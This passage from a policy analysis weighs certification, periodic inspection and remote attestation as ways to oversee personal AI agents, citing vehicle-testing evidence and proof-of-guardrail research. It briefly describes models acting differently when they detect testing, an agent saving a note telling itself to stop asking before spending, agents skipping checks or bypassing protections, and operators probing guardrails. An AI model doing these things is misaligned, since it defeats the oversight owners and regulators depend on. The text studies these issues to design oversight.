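Skills that an agent writes itself don't fit this system well, because Regulation 156 assumes that the maker prepares each update and assesses it before release. If the approval covers skills, the provider has to assess every edit that every agent makes. If it doesn't, an agent could write a skill that changes how it spends money without changing its spending number. The number would still correctly identify the provider's software, but an inspector would learn little from it about the agent's spending.

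The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device that uses AI describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced the December 2024 version covered in Foley's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*. A plan includes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without submitting a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

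Suppose a program looks for tumours on scans. Its plan might let the maker retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner, provided it still finds at least as many tumours on a fixed set of test images. If a retrained version fails this test, the maker can't release it under the plan. Using the program to diagnose a different disease would need a new application.

This is the best of the three models for an agent that edits its own skills, because the FDA's guidance also allows changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ between sites. A plan for an agent might let it write new skills if they use only tools and accounts the owner has already approved and pass a fixed set of tests. A skill that needed a new payment service would fall outside the plan.

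Testing would be expensive because someone would have to pay for the model on every run. If each new skill needed 299 runs to expose a rare fault, an agent that wrote three skills a week would need about 900 runs a week for one scenario. A plan limited to skills would also miss risky notes in memory, like those that Liang and colleagues studied, so some changes to memory would have to count as changes to the product.

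### The Cyber Resilience Act and open-source projects

The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's security law for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. It came into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages. The rules on bodies that assess products have applied since 11 June 2026. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The main duties begin on 11 December 2027, when makers will have to assess risks, design the product securely and provide security updates for its expected lifetime, normally at least five years.

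Software that an owner installs can be a product under the Act. Muse's app probably counts, together with the parts of Meta's cloud it needs to work. Most makers can assess their own products, but the Act sets stricter rules for "important" categories, including password managers, browsers and general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes. Whether a personal agent falls into one of these categories depends on its core function. An agent that mainly answers mail might avoid the stricter rules even if it can also control the door locks.

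Under the Act, a "substantial modification" requires a fresh assessment. If a provider sells an agent designed to write its own skills, the provider has to assess that ability as part of the product. A new skill would therefore probably count as a substantial modification only if it took the agent beyond its assessed purpose or weakened its security in a way the assessment hadn't covered. This leaves the provider responsible for limiting what the agent can write. An owner who alters an agent for private use takes on no duties, but someone who substantially modifies one and supplies it to others on the market takes on the maker's duties.

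The assessment also covers only cybersecurity. A provider would have to consider how an attacker could take over the agent through an email. The Act largely doesn't cover whether the agent might insult a stranger on its own initiative, as MJ Rathbun apparently did.

Free, open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity, and people who only contribute code have no duties. The Act also creates the role of open-source steward, for organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to software meant for commercial use. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some flaws and incidents, but authorities can't fine it for breaking these rules. A company that sells open-source software in one of the important categories may do its own assessment of the software, as long as it publishes the technical documents.

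### What exists for agents now

No government appears to run a compulsory certification scheme for personal agents. Most official work so far has been reminders about existing law, voluntary advice and early draft standards.

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) coordinates the work of four UK regulators, which cover competition and consumer protection, financial services, data protection, and communications. The DRCF's discussion paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026) recommended clear thresholds for when an agent must ask a human, but did not set policy. According to the law firm Wiggin, the DRCF also suggested that companies release new abilities in stages so that someone can monitor them in real time.

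The DRCF's joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), explains how existing law applies to personal agents and what each regulator is doing. On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) sent ministers a letter that also set out what the regulators expect of companies. In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) quotes the regulators' complaint that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". He also notes that the government has not published a position on agents that use public services for citizens.

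KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026) draws on two published accounts of the letter. Before launch, companies must find out whether they need authorisation, assess the risks and put safeguards in place. The letter lists fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations as risks. Companies must also assess changes to a product against the same requirements. This is close to a rule on updates, but the regulators have not announced a standard test or defined which changes are significant. For now, companies check their own products, and a regulator may question the result.

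The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has gone furthest, because it can already require a licence. It published *Our approach to Agentic AI* on 24 November 2026. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists activities that may need authorisation, including payment services, credit broking and financial advice. An agent might need authorisation to arrange a loan but not to explain one. Calling the company a technology provider doesn't change whether authorisation is needed.

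An FCA licence approves a business to carry out certain activities, so it doesn't certify that a particular agent is safe. The FCA looks at the firm's resources, managers and controls, among other things. It also plans to keep assessing services that companies deliver through agents, including how they change, which a single test before release couldn't do. The FCA expects banks to make their own checks on whether they are dealing with an agent and what the customer has allowed it to do. Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that banks are also expected to consider whether to accept an agent's payments at all.

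The UK's data protection regulator is at an earlier stage. In October it opened a six-week call for evidence to help it write guidance and a statutory code, according to *AI agents* (Neely, 2026). It also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent tests in which agents had reportedly bypassed protections.

American work on agent standards is voluntary. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reported in February that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would support industry standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity. NIST asked for comments on security by 9 March and on identity by 2 April (Pillsbury, 2026). Pillsbury, a law firm, expects the resulting standards to influence government purchasing and supervision. By late October the identity work had reached general design principles, which Booth (2026) discusses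 in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. With better identity standards, people could tell which agent is acting and for whom, but not whether it acts safely.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten further practices, such as monitoring for unexpected activity and preserving evidence. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents. None of them requires a company to submit a consumer product to anyone.

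Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access and autonomy in advance, make particular people accountable, test and monitor the agent, and teach users about their responsibilities. An agent's maker can claim to follow this advice without anyone examining the agent. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the country's industry ministry, assesses AI products that companies choose to submit. In March 2026 it announced trials of a standard for OpenClaw-style agents, covering permissions, the visibility of each step and control over risky behaviour. Because submission is voluntary, a company with a weak product can avoid assessment.

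Private certificates vary just as much. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages its AI, so two companies with the certificate may sell agents of very different quality. AIUC-1, from a company that works on insurance for AI agents, combines an audit with technical tests that the company repeats at least every quarter. This is closer to device certification, but it mainly serves businesses that sell agents to other businesses.

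### How Volkswagen's cars passed

In the United States, diesel cars had to pass an emissions test on rollers in a laboratory. The car followed a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments measured its exhaust. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. They did the work for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. In results published in May 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit on the rollers. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road too,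 so the standard was achievable and the high readings were probably not due to instrument error.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled nearly 500,000 cars in December 2014. California's regulator tested repaired cars and still found high emissions. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The US Environmental Protection Agency said about 482,000 cars were affected and emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen later put the worldwide total at about 11 million. Some of the US cars had been on the road with valid certificates for more than six years.

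Cheating was only part of the problem with laboratory tests. The official European test was far gentler than real driving. In 2014 the same research group reported that modern diesel cars from several makers emitted, on average, about seven times the European limit on the road. Since 2017, the EU has also required new models to pass a test on public roads.

Testing an agent only before release could miss failures for two reasons. Some models detect signs that they are being tested and may change their behaviour, even though no engineer wrote a rule for this. An agent with an empty memory and a tidy invented mailbox also has an easier task than one with two years of notes, forty skills and an owner who is tired of approving its requests.

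A regulator could test agents the way the researchers tested cars. It could open ordinary accounts without telling the provider, create a fictional owner for each, and let the agents handle mail and errands for several weeks. It could then run the laboratory scenarios on these accounts and compare the results. No real owner would have to consent. But an invented life only approximates a real one, and the model might detect the difference. If the results were much worse than in the laboratory, the regulator could refuse to approve the next version until the provider explained why. Refusal would put pressure on an agent provider sooner than on a car maker, since providers release new models every few months.

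### What the owner changes, and software without a maker

A certificate describes the release that the laboratory tested. Suppose an owner receives an approved version of OpenClaw that uses a certain model and has a rule to ask before spending. The owner adds five skills and switches to a cheaper model, and the agent later saves a note telling itself to stop asking. The certificate still accurately describes the original release, but it is now weak evidence about this agent. Even if the owner changes nothing, someone has to prove that the certified version is still running, which is the purpose of remote attestation.

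Researchers keep finding new flaws in OpenClaw, so it needs frequent updates. If a certificate covered only the exact version tested, owners would have to choose between a certified version with known flaws and a safer, uncertified one. The Cyber Resilience Act's treatment of security fixes largely avoids this problem. But a new model can change the agent's behaviour in every task, even if the rest of the software stays the same. A certification scheme for agents should therefore keep certificates valid after ordinary security fixes and require new behaviour tests for each new model.

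Certification also needs a maker who can pay for tests, answer an auditor and carry out a recall. Meta and OpenAI can do all of this. A group of volunteers may have no money for a laboratory and no way to reach the people who downloaded its code, and anyone can publish a modified copy under another name. Financial licensing is limited in the same way, because UK law requires authorisation only for regulated activities carried on as a business, and someone who connects a free agent to their own bank account is not running a business.

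Authorities can still regulate companies that make money from volunteer-built agents. If a company sells a small home computer with OpenClaw already installed, the Cyber Resilience Act will treat the company as the maker of that product. From December 2027, the company will have to check the open-source parts it uses, fix any flaws it finds and report them to the project's maintainers. These requirements would cover people who buy a ready-made agent, but not those who install OpenClaw themselves.

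## Periodic checks of agents in use, on the model of vehicle inspection

Certification covers an agent as its maker released it, and it leaves out agents that owners assemble themselves. Similarly, a car model may have excellent brakes when an authority approves it, but the brakes on each car wear out, and owners may fit different wheels. Many governments therefore require each car to be inspected every year or two. A periodic check of agents would likewise cover the version, skills and settings an agent has at the time of the check. Researchers have studied vehicle inspection for decades, and their results are the best guide to what such checks could achieve.

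### How a roadworthiness test works

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/45/EU* (2014) sets minimum standards for vehicle inspection in EU countries. A car has its first test four years after registration and another every two years after that. A country may run the tests itself or authorise private firms, including garages that also do repairs. Inspectors confirm the car's identity and check its brakes, steering, lights, tyres, suspension, bodywork and emissions. EU Monitor's summary, *Directive 2014/45*, adds that inspectors must be free of conflicts of interest. Countries can also require an extra test after an accident or a change of owner, or at 160,000 km.

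The European Parliament and Council sorted vehicle defects into three grades. A car with only minor defects passes, though the owner must still fix them. A car with a major defect, such as one that puts other road users at risk, fails and needs another test within two months. If a defect is dangerous, the authorities may ban the car from public roads until it is repaired.

Britain's version is the MOT test, named after the former Ministry of Transport. Cars and light vans need one at three years old and then every year. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency authorises the test stations, approves each tester and can stop either from testing, according to its *MOT testing data for Great Britain*. Most stations are private garages.

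In Britain, 28.1% of vehicles failed the MOT test in 2025, down from 40% in 2013/14, according to DVSA figures cited by the booking site BookMyGarage. Tyrepress' *Study shows ‘shocking’ number of vans failed MOT test last year* reported a higher failure rate for vans, 36% in 2023–24. In Northern Ireland, where a government agency carries out the tests, 80.4% of private cars passed in one quarter of 2025, according to NISRA, the official statistics agency. The difference doesn't mean British garages are stricter, because cars in Northern Ireland take their first test a year later and the British figure includes faults that the garage fixed on the spot.

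The test doesn't require a power to search anyone's property. An owner who refuses it can leave the car in a garage or drive it on private land, but may not use it on a public road. The test is therefore designed to rely on the owner's consent, and the consequence of refusing is clear in advance.

The European Commission proposed revising the EU's rules on 24 April 2025 (Council of the EU, *Preparation of the Council meeting*, 2025). The proposal included yearly tests for cars and vans over ten years old. Member states rejected that part on 4 December, according to FIVA's *EU monthly Update* (2025), a newsletter for owners of historic vehicles. *EU Member States cut back on vital vehicle checks* (2025), from the road safety group ETSC, condemned their position as dangerous. The European Parliament voted on 21 May 2026 to open negotiations, but it also opposes more frequent tests for older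 cars, according to Agence Europe's *Periodic roadworthiness tests* (2026). By mid-June the negotiators had a working document for comparing their positions, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Since both sides reject yearly tests for older cars, the final law probably won't include them.

### Whether the tests prevent crashes

The best evidence on whether vehicle inspection prevents accidents comes from a randomised trial in Norway, reported in Stein Fosser's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Effects of Periodic Motor Vehicle Inspection on Accident Rates* (1992). Inspectors examined 46,000 cars every year for three years, another 46,000 once and 112,000 not at all. Fosser found no difference in accident rates over four years, although the inspected cars were in better condition. Random assignment matters because people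 who look after their cars may also drive more carefully, which would make inspections look more effective than they are.

Norway also had roadside inspections, so the trial measured only what periodic tests added to them. It could also have missed a small benefit. *L'efficacité du contrôle périodique des véhicules*, a French essay on the trial from wheelchair.ch, puts the smallest difference the trial could detect at about 3%.

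Norway introduced periodic car inspections on a large scale after 1995. *Effects on Accidents of Periodic Motor Vehicle Inspection in Norway* (Christensen and Elvik, 2007) combined an insurance company's accident data with inspection records to study their effect. Cars with defects had more accidents, and inspections greatly reduced the number of defects, yet the accident rate didn't fall. One possible explanation is that people drive more cautiously when they know their car is in poor condition. Another is that people who neglect their cars take more risks in general and would have more accidents in any car.

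A study from New Zealand was more favourable. Cars there then needed a check every year until they were six years old and every six months after that. *Road safety benefits of vehicle roadworthiness inspections in New Zealand and Victoria* (Keall, Stephan and colleagues, 2012) estimated how crashes and faults changed when cars reached six years. It linked the more frequent checks to 8% fewer injury crashes and 13.5% fewer faults, though the crash estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 15%). The extra checks cost motorists about $250 million a year, and Keall and colleagues judged them very unlikely to be worth the cost.

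The true benefit is probably towards the lower end of that range. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of changes to vehicle safety inspection frequencies* (Swift, 2025), a New Zealand government analysis, found that defects accounted for only 0.9% of injury crashes from 2004 to 2013. Police miss many defects because they rarely have time to examine a crashed car thoroughly, but they would have to miss most of them for an 8% reduction to be plausible.

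New Jersey ended its safety inspections in August 2010 but kept its emissions tests. Hoagland and Woolley's *It's No Accident* (2018) compared the state with a "synthetic" New Jersey, a weighted average of states that still inspected cars and had similar crash trends before the repeal. For deaths involving car failure, the average was 41% Massachusetts, 32% Virginia and 26% Rhode Island. It found no significant rise through 2015 in these deaths or in the share of fatal crashes that involved car failure.

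Their data covered only fatal crashes, few of which involve car failure, so they could have missed a modest rise. A newspaper analysis of all crashes also found no rise. According to Claims Journal's *No Rise in New Jersey Crashes Despite End of DMV Safety Inspections* (2014), malfunctions played a part in about 2% of crashes both before and after the repeal, which saved the state about $12 million a year.

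Texas followed on 1 January 2025, when it stopped requiring safety inspections for noncommercial vehicles. Bernier (2025), in *Most Austin-area drivers will still need a vehicle inspection*, reported that 17 counties kept their yearly emissions tests. The state transport department, TxDOT, has since published crash figures for the first year after the repeal. The table below covers rural crashes, for which comparable figures from before it are available. The latest figures are from TxDOT's *Crash Contributing Factors 2025* (2026), and the oldest are its figures for 2019.

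| Defect that police reported | 2019 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 735 | 781 | 750 |
| Tyres | 2,245 | 2,092 | 2,005 |
| Steering | 454 | 471 | 513 |

Compared with TxDOT's 2023 figures, crashes with defective brakes or tyres fell by about 4% and those with defective steering rose by 9%. Road deaths fell by 9.4% between 2024 and 2025, according to TxDOT's *Texas Motor Vehicle Traffic Crash Facts Calendar Year 2025*, but most of those deaths have nothing to do with defects. It's too early to judge the repeal, because many cars on the road in 2025 had passed an inspection in 2024 and any harm from neglected repairs would take time to appear.

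Inspections probably prevent some crashes. In 2014 New Zealand moved cars built since 2000 from six-monthly to yearly checks. According to a Ministry of Transport impact statement, later evaluations found a statistically significant rise in the likelihood of crashes involving vehicle faults. The government still decided to reduce checks again. Under the Ministry's *Land Transport Rule Vehicle Standards Compliance Amendment 2026*, most light vehicles under 14 years old will need a check only every two years. The changes start on 1 November 2026, according to NZTA's *Inspection news 22*. Swift estimated that a change of this kind would mean about 1.3 million fewer inspections and 3 to 7 more fatal or serious-injury crashes a year. The savings would be worth roughly 5 to 12 times the cost of those crashes.

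### Why finding defects differs from preventing harm

An inspection prevents a crash only if the car has a dangerous defect, the inspector finds it, the owner would not have repaired it anyway, and it would have caused a crash before the next test. If defects cause 3% of crashes and inspections halve the number of defects, crashes fall by about 1.5%, which is less than Fosser's trial could detect. So the failure rate is a poor measure of how much harm inspections prevent.

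Nobody has measured how much of the harm agents do comes from defects that an inspector could find. The share could be much higher than for cars. A driver may use worn tyres for months without an accident, but attackers search the internet for software with known flaws, so an exposed, outdated agent is more likely to be exploited. But some harmful behaviour does not require a known software flaw. Liang and colleagues' agents skipped important checks because of a note they had written after an ordinary conversation, and a version check would have missed the problem.

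Owners may also take more risks because their agent has passed. They might let it make payments without asking, as a driver with new brakes might follow the car in front more closely.

A regulator could test the benefit with a trial like Fosser's. It would recruit owners willing to have their agents checked, inspect a random half of the agents, and compare stolen passwords, unauthorised payments and complaints between the two halves. Suppose that 1% of unchecked agents are hijacked each year and that checks halve this rate. The trial would then need roughly 4,700 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Rarer harms would require a much larger trial, which a provider with millions of users could run fairly easily.

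### Inspectors who pass what they should fail

Vehicle tests may also prevent few crashes because some inspectors do them badly. In Scoop's *UC Researcher Says Time To Review The Governance System For Vehicle Testing* (2013), the management researcher Pavel Castka argues that the quality and consistency of tests matter more than their frequency.

Thomas Hubbard studied emissions tests at private garages in California and found evidence that garages helped cars pass (*An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, 1998). His *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (2002) shows that garages had a reason to do this, because drivers were more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. A garage that also does repairs can make money by failing a sound car, but it loses customers if it becomes known for being strict.

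Some inspectors take bribes. In *Environmental Regulations and Corruption* (2015), Paulina Oliva studied emissions tests in Mexico City, where technicians could test a clean "donor" car and record the results under the customer's number plate. When one donor stood in for several cars, consecutive tests had suspiciously similar readings. Oliva used this pattern to estimate that nearly a tenth of owners cheated, typically by paying a bribe of about $20.

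A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a different system:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
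- Other teams repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the factories also cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

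If an agent's owner chose and paid the inspector, the inspector would have the same reason to be lenient as the Californian garages. A scheme could instead collect fees in a central fund and assign inspectors at random. Because software is easy to copy, a regulator could also test inspectors by giving several of them identical agents with a planted malicious skill and seeing who reports it.

Random assignment conflicts with consent, however. Owners are more likely to open an agent to someone they trust, and a system like Gujarat's would not let them choose the inspector. One compromise would be to let an owner reject an assigned inspector and receive another random one, with a limit on how often. Another would be to give the inspector so little access that the owner hardly needs to trust them.

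An owner could also do the equivalent of presenting a donor car, by installing a clean copy of OpenClaw for the inspection and going back to the usual one afterwards. Checking at unpredictable times would make this harder, but the inspector would still need proof that the agent they examined is the one the owner uses.

### How fast a check goes stale

Cars deteriorate slowly enough that a yearly test stays informative. In Swift's model, a car's risk returns to a baseline when it passes an inspection and then rises every week. For cars aged 10 to 14, the baseline is about 6 crashes involving a detectable defect for every 1,000 other crashes. A year later, the modeled figure is about 17, nearly three times as high but still small.

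An agent can change overnight, so the same interval would mean much less. Suppose that safety-relevant changes, such as a new skill, a looser permission or a different model, arrive at random at an average rate of r per month. The chance that an agent has had no such change t months after its check is e^(−rt). If inspectors check every agent once every T months and spread the checks evenly over time, the average share of agents still in their inspected state is:

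**(1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)**

This is the average of e^(−rt) from one check (t = 0) to the next (t = T). The table gives the result for three values of r, all assumed because nobody seems to have measured the rate for personal agents.

| Time between checks | One change every 10 months (r = 0.1) | One every 2 months (r = 0.5) | Two a month (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 38% | 8% | 2% |
| One year | 58% | 17% | 4% |
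| Three months | 86% | 52% | 17% |
| One month | 95% | 79% | 43% |
| A quarter of a month | 99% | 94% | 79% |

If agents change once every two months, the results of yearly checks are correct for only about a sixth of them at any given time. Checking about once a week raises this to 94%. This rate of change, the highest considered, is plausible for an inspection that certifies an agent has every important fix. OpenClaw received about six security advisories a day in early 2026, and if only one in a hundred mattered for a particular owner, that would be nearly two a month.

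The formula assumes that all agents change at the same rate, which they don't. Suppose half of them never change and the other half change once a month on average. The average is still 0.5 changes a month, but with yearly checks 54% of agents would be in their inspected state instead of 17%. The higher figure is not very reassuring, because nearly all of these would be the agents that never change. A change can also make an agent safer, and several changes may happen together when an owner adds skills in one evening.

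A better approach would be to check an agent when something important changes, as EU countries can do with cars after an accident or a change of owner. Adding a bank account, switching to another model or installing a skill that runs shell commands could each trigger a new check. The agent's software would have to report the change, though, and an owner who wanted to avoid the check could try to block the report. A scheme could add a monthly check to catch unreported changes.

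### Who could check agents, and at what cost

Weekly checks would have to be automated, because visits by a human inspector would be too expensive. Swift puts the fee for a New Zealand car inspection at NZ$50–90 and the owner's time at 30 to 60 minutes. At those rates, 48 agent checks a year would cost NZ$2,400 to NZ$4,320 and take 24 to 48 hours of the owner's time.

The provider of a hosted agent could check every machine daily at little cost. Meta already runs the software that holds a Muse's permissions and could compare that software with the approved version. But Meta would be inspecting its own product, so an outside body would need to repeat a random sample of the checks.

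For OpenClaw, a small program on the owner's computer could compare the version, settings and published skills with a public list and send only a pass or the name of the failed item. A security company, a consumer association or the company that rents out the server could operate it. Once written, the program would cost almost nothing to run, but someone would have to pay to keep the list up to date and investigate false alarms. An owner could also alter the program to always report a pass.

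Behaviour tests would be much less frequent because of their cost. A 95% chance of seeing any fault that appears in 5% of runs requires running each scenario 59 times, or 1,180 runs for 20 scenarios. At an assumed 20 cents per run in model fees, that is $236 for each agent, before paying anyone to examine the failures. This could be reasonable once a year for an agent that runs a business, but few people would pay it for one that sorts their mail. A regulator could instead use public money to test a random sample of agents whose owners consent.

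A human inspector would be most useful after an automated check had failed, or for skills that the owner or the agent had written. As with cars, the scheme would need grades of failure. An untidy skill description might be a minor defect. An unpatched flaw that nobody can reach from outside might be a major defect, with two weeks allowed for repair. A skill that sends passwords to a stranger would be a dangerous defect, and the agent should stop using the owner's accounts until someone removes the skill.

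### What would count as an agent's public road

Vehicle law regulates cars on public roads because that is where they endanger other people. An agent is more like a car on private land when it searches its owner's files, drafts letters for the owner to send or summarises downloaded articles. It becomes like a car on a public road when it writes to other people, publishes something, makes payments or logs in to someone else's service.

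An inspection rule could apply only to these activities. An owner who refused the check could no longer use the agent to act on others but could still use it for private work. A narrower rule would leave the owner freer to choose. EU countries may exempt vehicles used only on small islands, and a scheme for agents could similarly exempt those that message only the owner's family.

Periodic checks would be harder to enforce for agents than for cars. The state controls access to public roads, and every car carries a number plate that police can check. Even so, New Zealand's Ministry of Transport estimates that 13–16% of registered vehicles that need an inspection don't have a valid one, and these vehicles are overrepresented in crashes where police record a vehicle fault. Agents have no common identifier like a number plate, and they use services run by thousands of mail companies, banks and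 websites. Each of these could refuse unchecked agents under its own rules, but it would first have to tell agents apart from their owners.

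## Remote attestation: proving what is running without opening it

If a program checks an agent on the owner's own computer, the owner can alter that program to report a pass every time. With remote attestation, the computer's hardware signs the report with a key the owner can't copy, so the owner no longer controls the report. But the signed report covers only what the hardware measured, which for a personal agent is usually the program and not the skills and memory the agent has built up since.

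### How a machine reports what it has loaded

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, defines the roles in remote attestation. It provides a common vocabulary but does not specify message formats.

| Role | Task | Who could do it for a personal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The computer the agent runs on |
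| Endorser | Vouches that the hardware measures and signs correctly | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the fingerprints of known software | The OpenClaw project or a certification body |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with those fingerprints and issues a result | A testing laboratory |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | A regulator |

Measurement begins when the computer starts. Code that the manufacturer fixed in read-only memory computes the fingerprint of the bootloader (the program that starts the operating system) and only then runs it. The bootloader does the same for the core of the operating system, which can do the same for the agent's software. A protected register accumulates the results:

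**new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))**

H is the function that computes a fingerprint, and ‖ joins two values end to end. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. A malicious bootloader could record false fingerprints for everything that loads after it, but its own fingerprint is in the register before it runs.

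The verifier then sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and the hardware signs the register's value together with the nonce. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks on the reply. The signature must trace back to the chip maker, the measurement must match an approved value, and the nonce must be fresh. Without a nonce, an owner could record a good reply and replay it in later inspections.

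An ordinary security chip can record which software started, but it doesn't protect a program while it runs. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that runs code shielded from the rest of the machine and can attest to that code. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* uses an industry group's definition, under which outsiders, including system administrators and anyone with physical access to the hardware, can't read or alter data in the environment while a program is using it. Early versions had little memory. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) lists newer ones from AMD, Intel and Amazon that can hold a whole virtual machine.

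### An exchange with one owner's agent

The owner in the earlier example lets OpenClaw pay by card, wants it to ask before spending more than $50, and won't let anyone read its memory. Suppose this owner moves the agent to a rented cloud machine with a trusted execution environment and uses a release that enforces the $50 rule in code. A regulator wants to know whether the agent is running that release.

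1. The project publishes the release's source code and its expected measurement. Anyone can rebuild the release to confirm that the two match.
2. The owner starts the release. The hardware measures the whole software image, including the harness and the spending rule. The software then creates a new pair of keys inside the environment, a private one for signing messages and a public one for checking them.
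3. The owner agrees to the check, and the verifier sends a nonce.
4. The hardware signs the measurement, the nonce and the new public key.
5. The verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the measurement.
6. The verifier gives the owner a signed result, valid for a day, which the owner passes to the regulator.

Birkholz and colleagues call this arrangement the passport model, because the owner's machine obtains a document and presents it to others. In their background-check model, the regulator would receive the raw evidence and forward it to the verifier. The passport model is better suited to inspections that require consent, since the owner decides who gets the result and the regulator never handles the evidence.

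| What an inspector might ask | What the exchange shows |
|---|---|
| Which release started? | The exact release |
| Does it enforce the $50 rule? | Yes, if the rule is in the measured code; nothing about a rule in a memory file |
| Is the answer current? | The signature is new, but the measurement may date from when the agent started |
| Which skills does it have? | Only those in the release, unless the harness also measures later ones |
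| Which model does it use? | At most, which company's service the harness calls |
| What is in its memory, and what has it done? | Nothing |
| Does the owner run another agent? | Nothing, though messages signed with the new key must come from this one |

Old measurements are a serious problem for software that rewrites itself. If an agent started three weeks ago and wrote itself a skill yesterday, the hardware will put a new signature on a three-week-old measurement that doesn't include the skill. The harness could measure each skill before using it, but a skill the agent wrote would match no published fingerprint, so the verifier could detect it but would have no way to judge it. The fingerprints of published skills would also reveal which ones the owner uses, including any for health or debt.

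An audit of WhatsApp's shielded AI service shows that security depends heavily on what the measurement covers. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports 28 issues, including eight that could have let attackers bypass the service's privacy guarantees. Its first lesson is never to trust data outside the measurement, which includes most of the data that makes an agent personal.

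The model is usually outside the measurement too. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives the example of someone who runs OpenClaw in a shielded Amazon machine and confirms that it loaded the right software. The agent still sends its prompts to Anthropic's Claude, so Anthropic can read them. A model company could attest to its own servers, but the largest models don't fit in a single trusted execution environment.

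Birkholz and colleagues warn that attestation evidence can reveal a great deal about a device and its user, and that attackers could use it to find machines with weak firmware. Direct anonymous attestation reduces the risk by proving that a machine belongs to a large group of genuine ones without identifying it. Before sending the verifier anything, an owner can also require it to attest to its own software.

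### Proving that a guardrail checked an action

If the hardware is sound, the exchange above proves that the machine loaded the release. It doesn't prove that the agent behaves safely, or that any guardrail checked a particular action, such as last Tuesday's payment. A guardrail is a program that checks what an agent reads, writes or does and blocks whatever breaks its rules.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed to prove that a guardrail ran. It is meant for a stranger who talks to someone else's agent, for example on Telegram, and can otherwise rely only on the operator's claim that the agent uses a guardrail.

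The system puts the guardrail in a wrapper, a public program that handles all the agent's inputs and outputs, and its tool calls where there are any. The wrapper starts in a trusted execution environment, where the hardware measures it. The operator then loads the private agent into it, and the hardware doesn't measure that part. When a message *x* leads to a response *r*, the hardware signs two values:

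- *m*, the measurement of the wrapper and its guardrail
- *d* = H(*x*, *r*), a fingerprint of the message and response together

The stranger can calculate *m* from the public code and *d* from their own copy of the conversation. If the operator altered the guardrail, *m* won't match, and if they altered the response afterwards, *d* won't match. In simulated attacks, the check caught all 10 altered guardrails, all 100 altered attestations and all 100 altered responses. The operator's instructions to the agent stayed private.

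Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw and the model GPT-5.1 on Amazon's hardware. They measured an average added delay of 34%, with individual steps taking 25% to 38% longer. In one test, generating a response took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1, and producing the attestation added another 0.1 seconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small ordinary server they compared it with, because the enclave (Amazon's shielded area) has to keep the guardrail's whole software environment in memory. An agent that is always on would cost about $138 a month instead of $7.50.

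A valid proof can accompany a harmful response. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails in the experiment, caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. Because the guardrail's code has to be public, a malicious operator can also practise on a private copy until something gets through. Jin and colleagues conclude that nobody should advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

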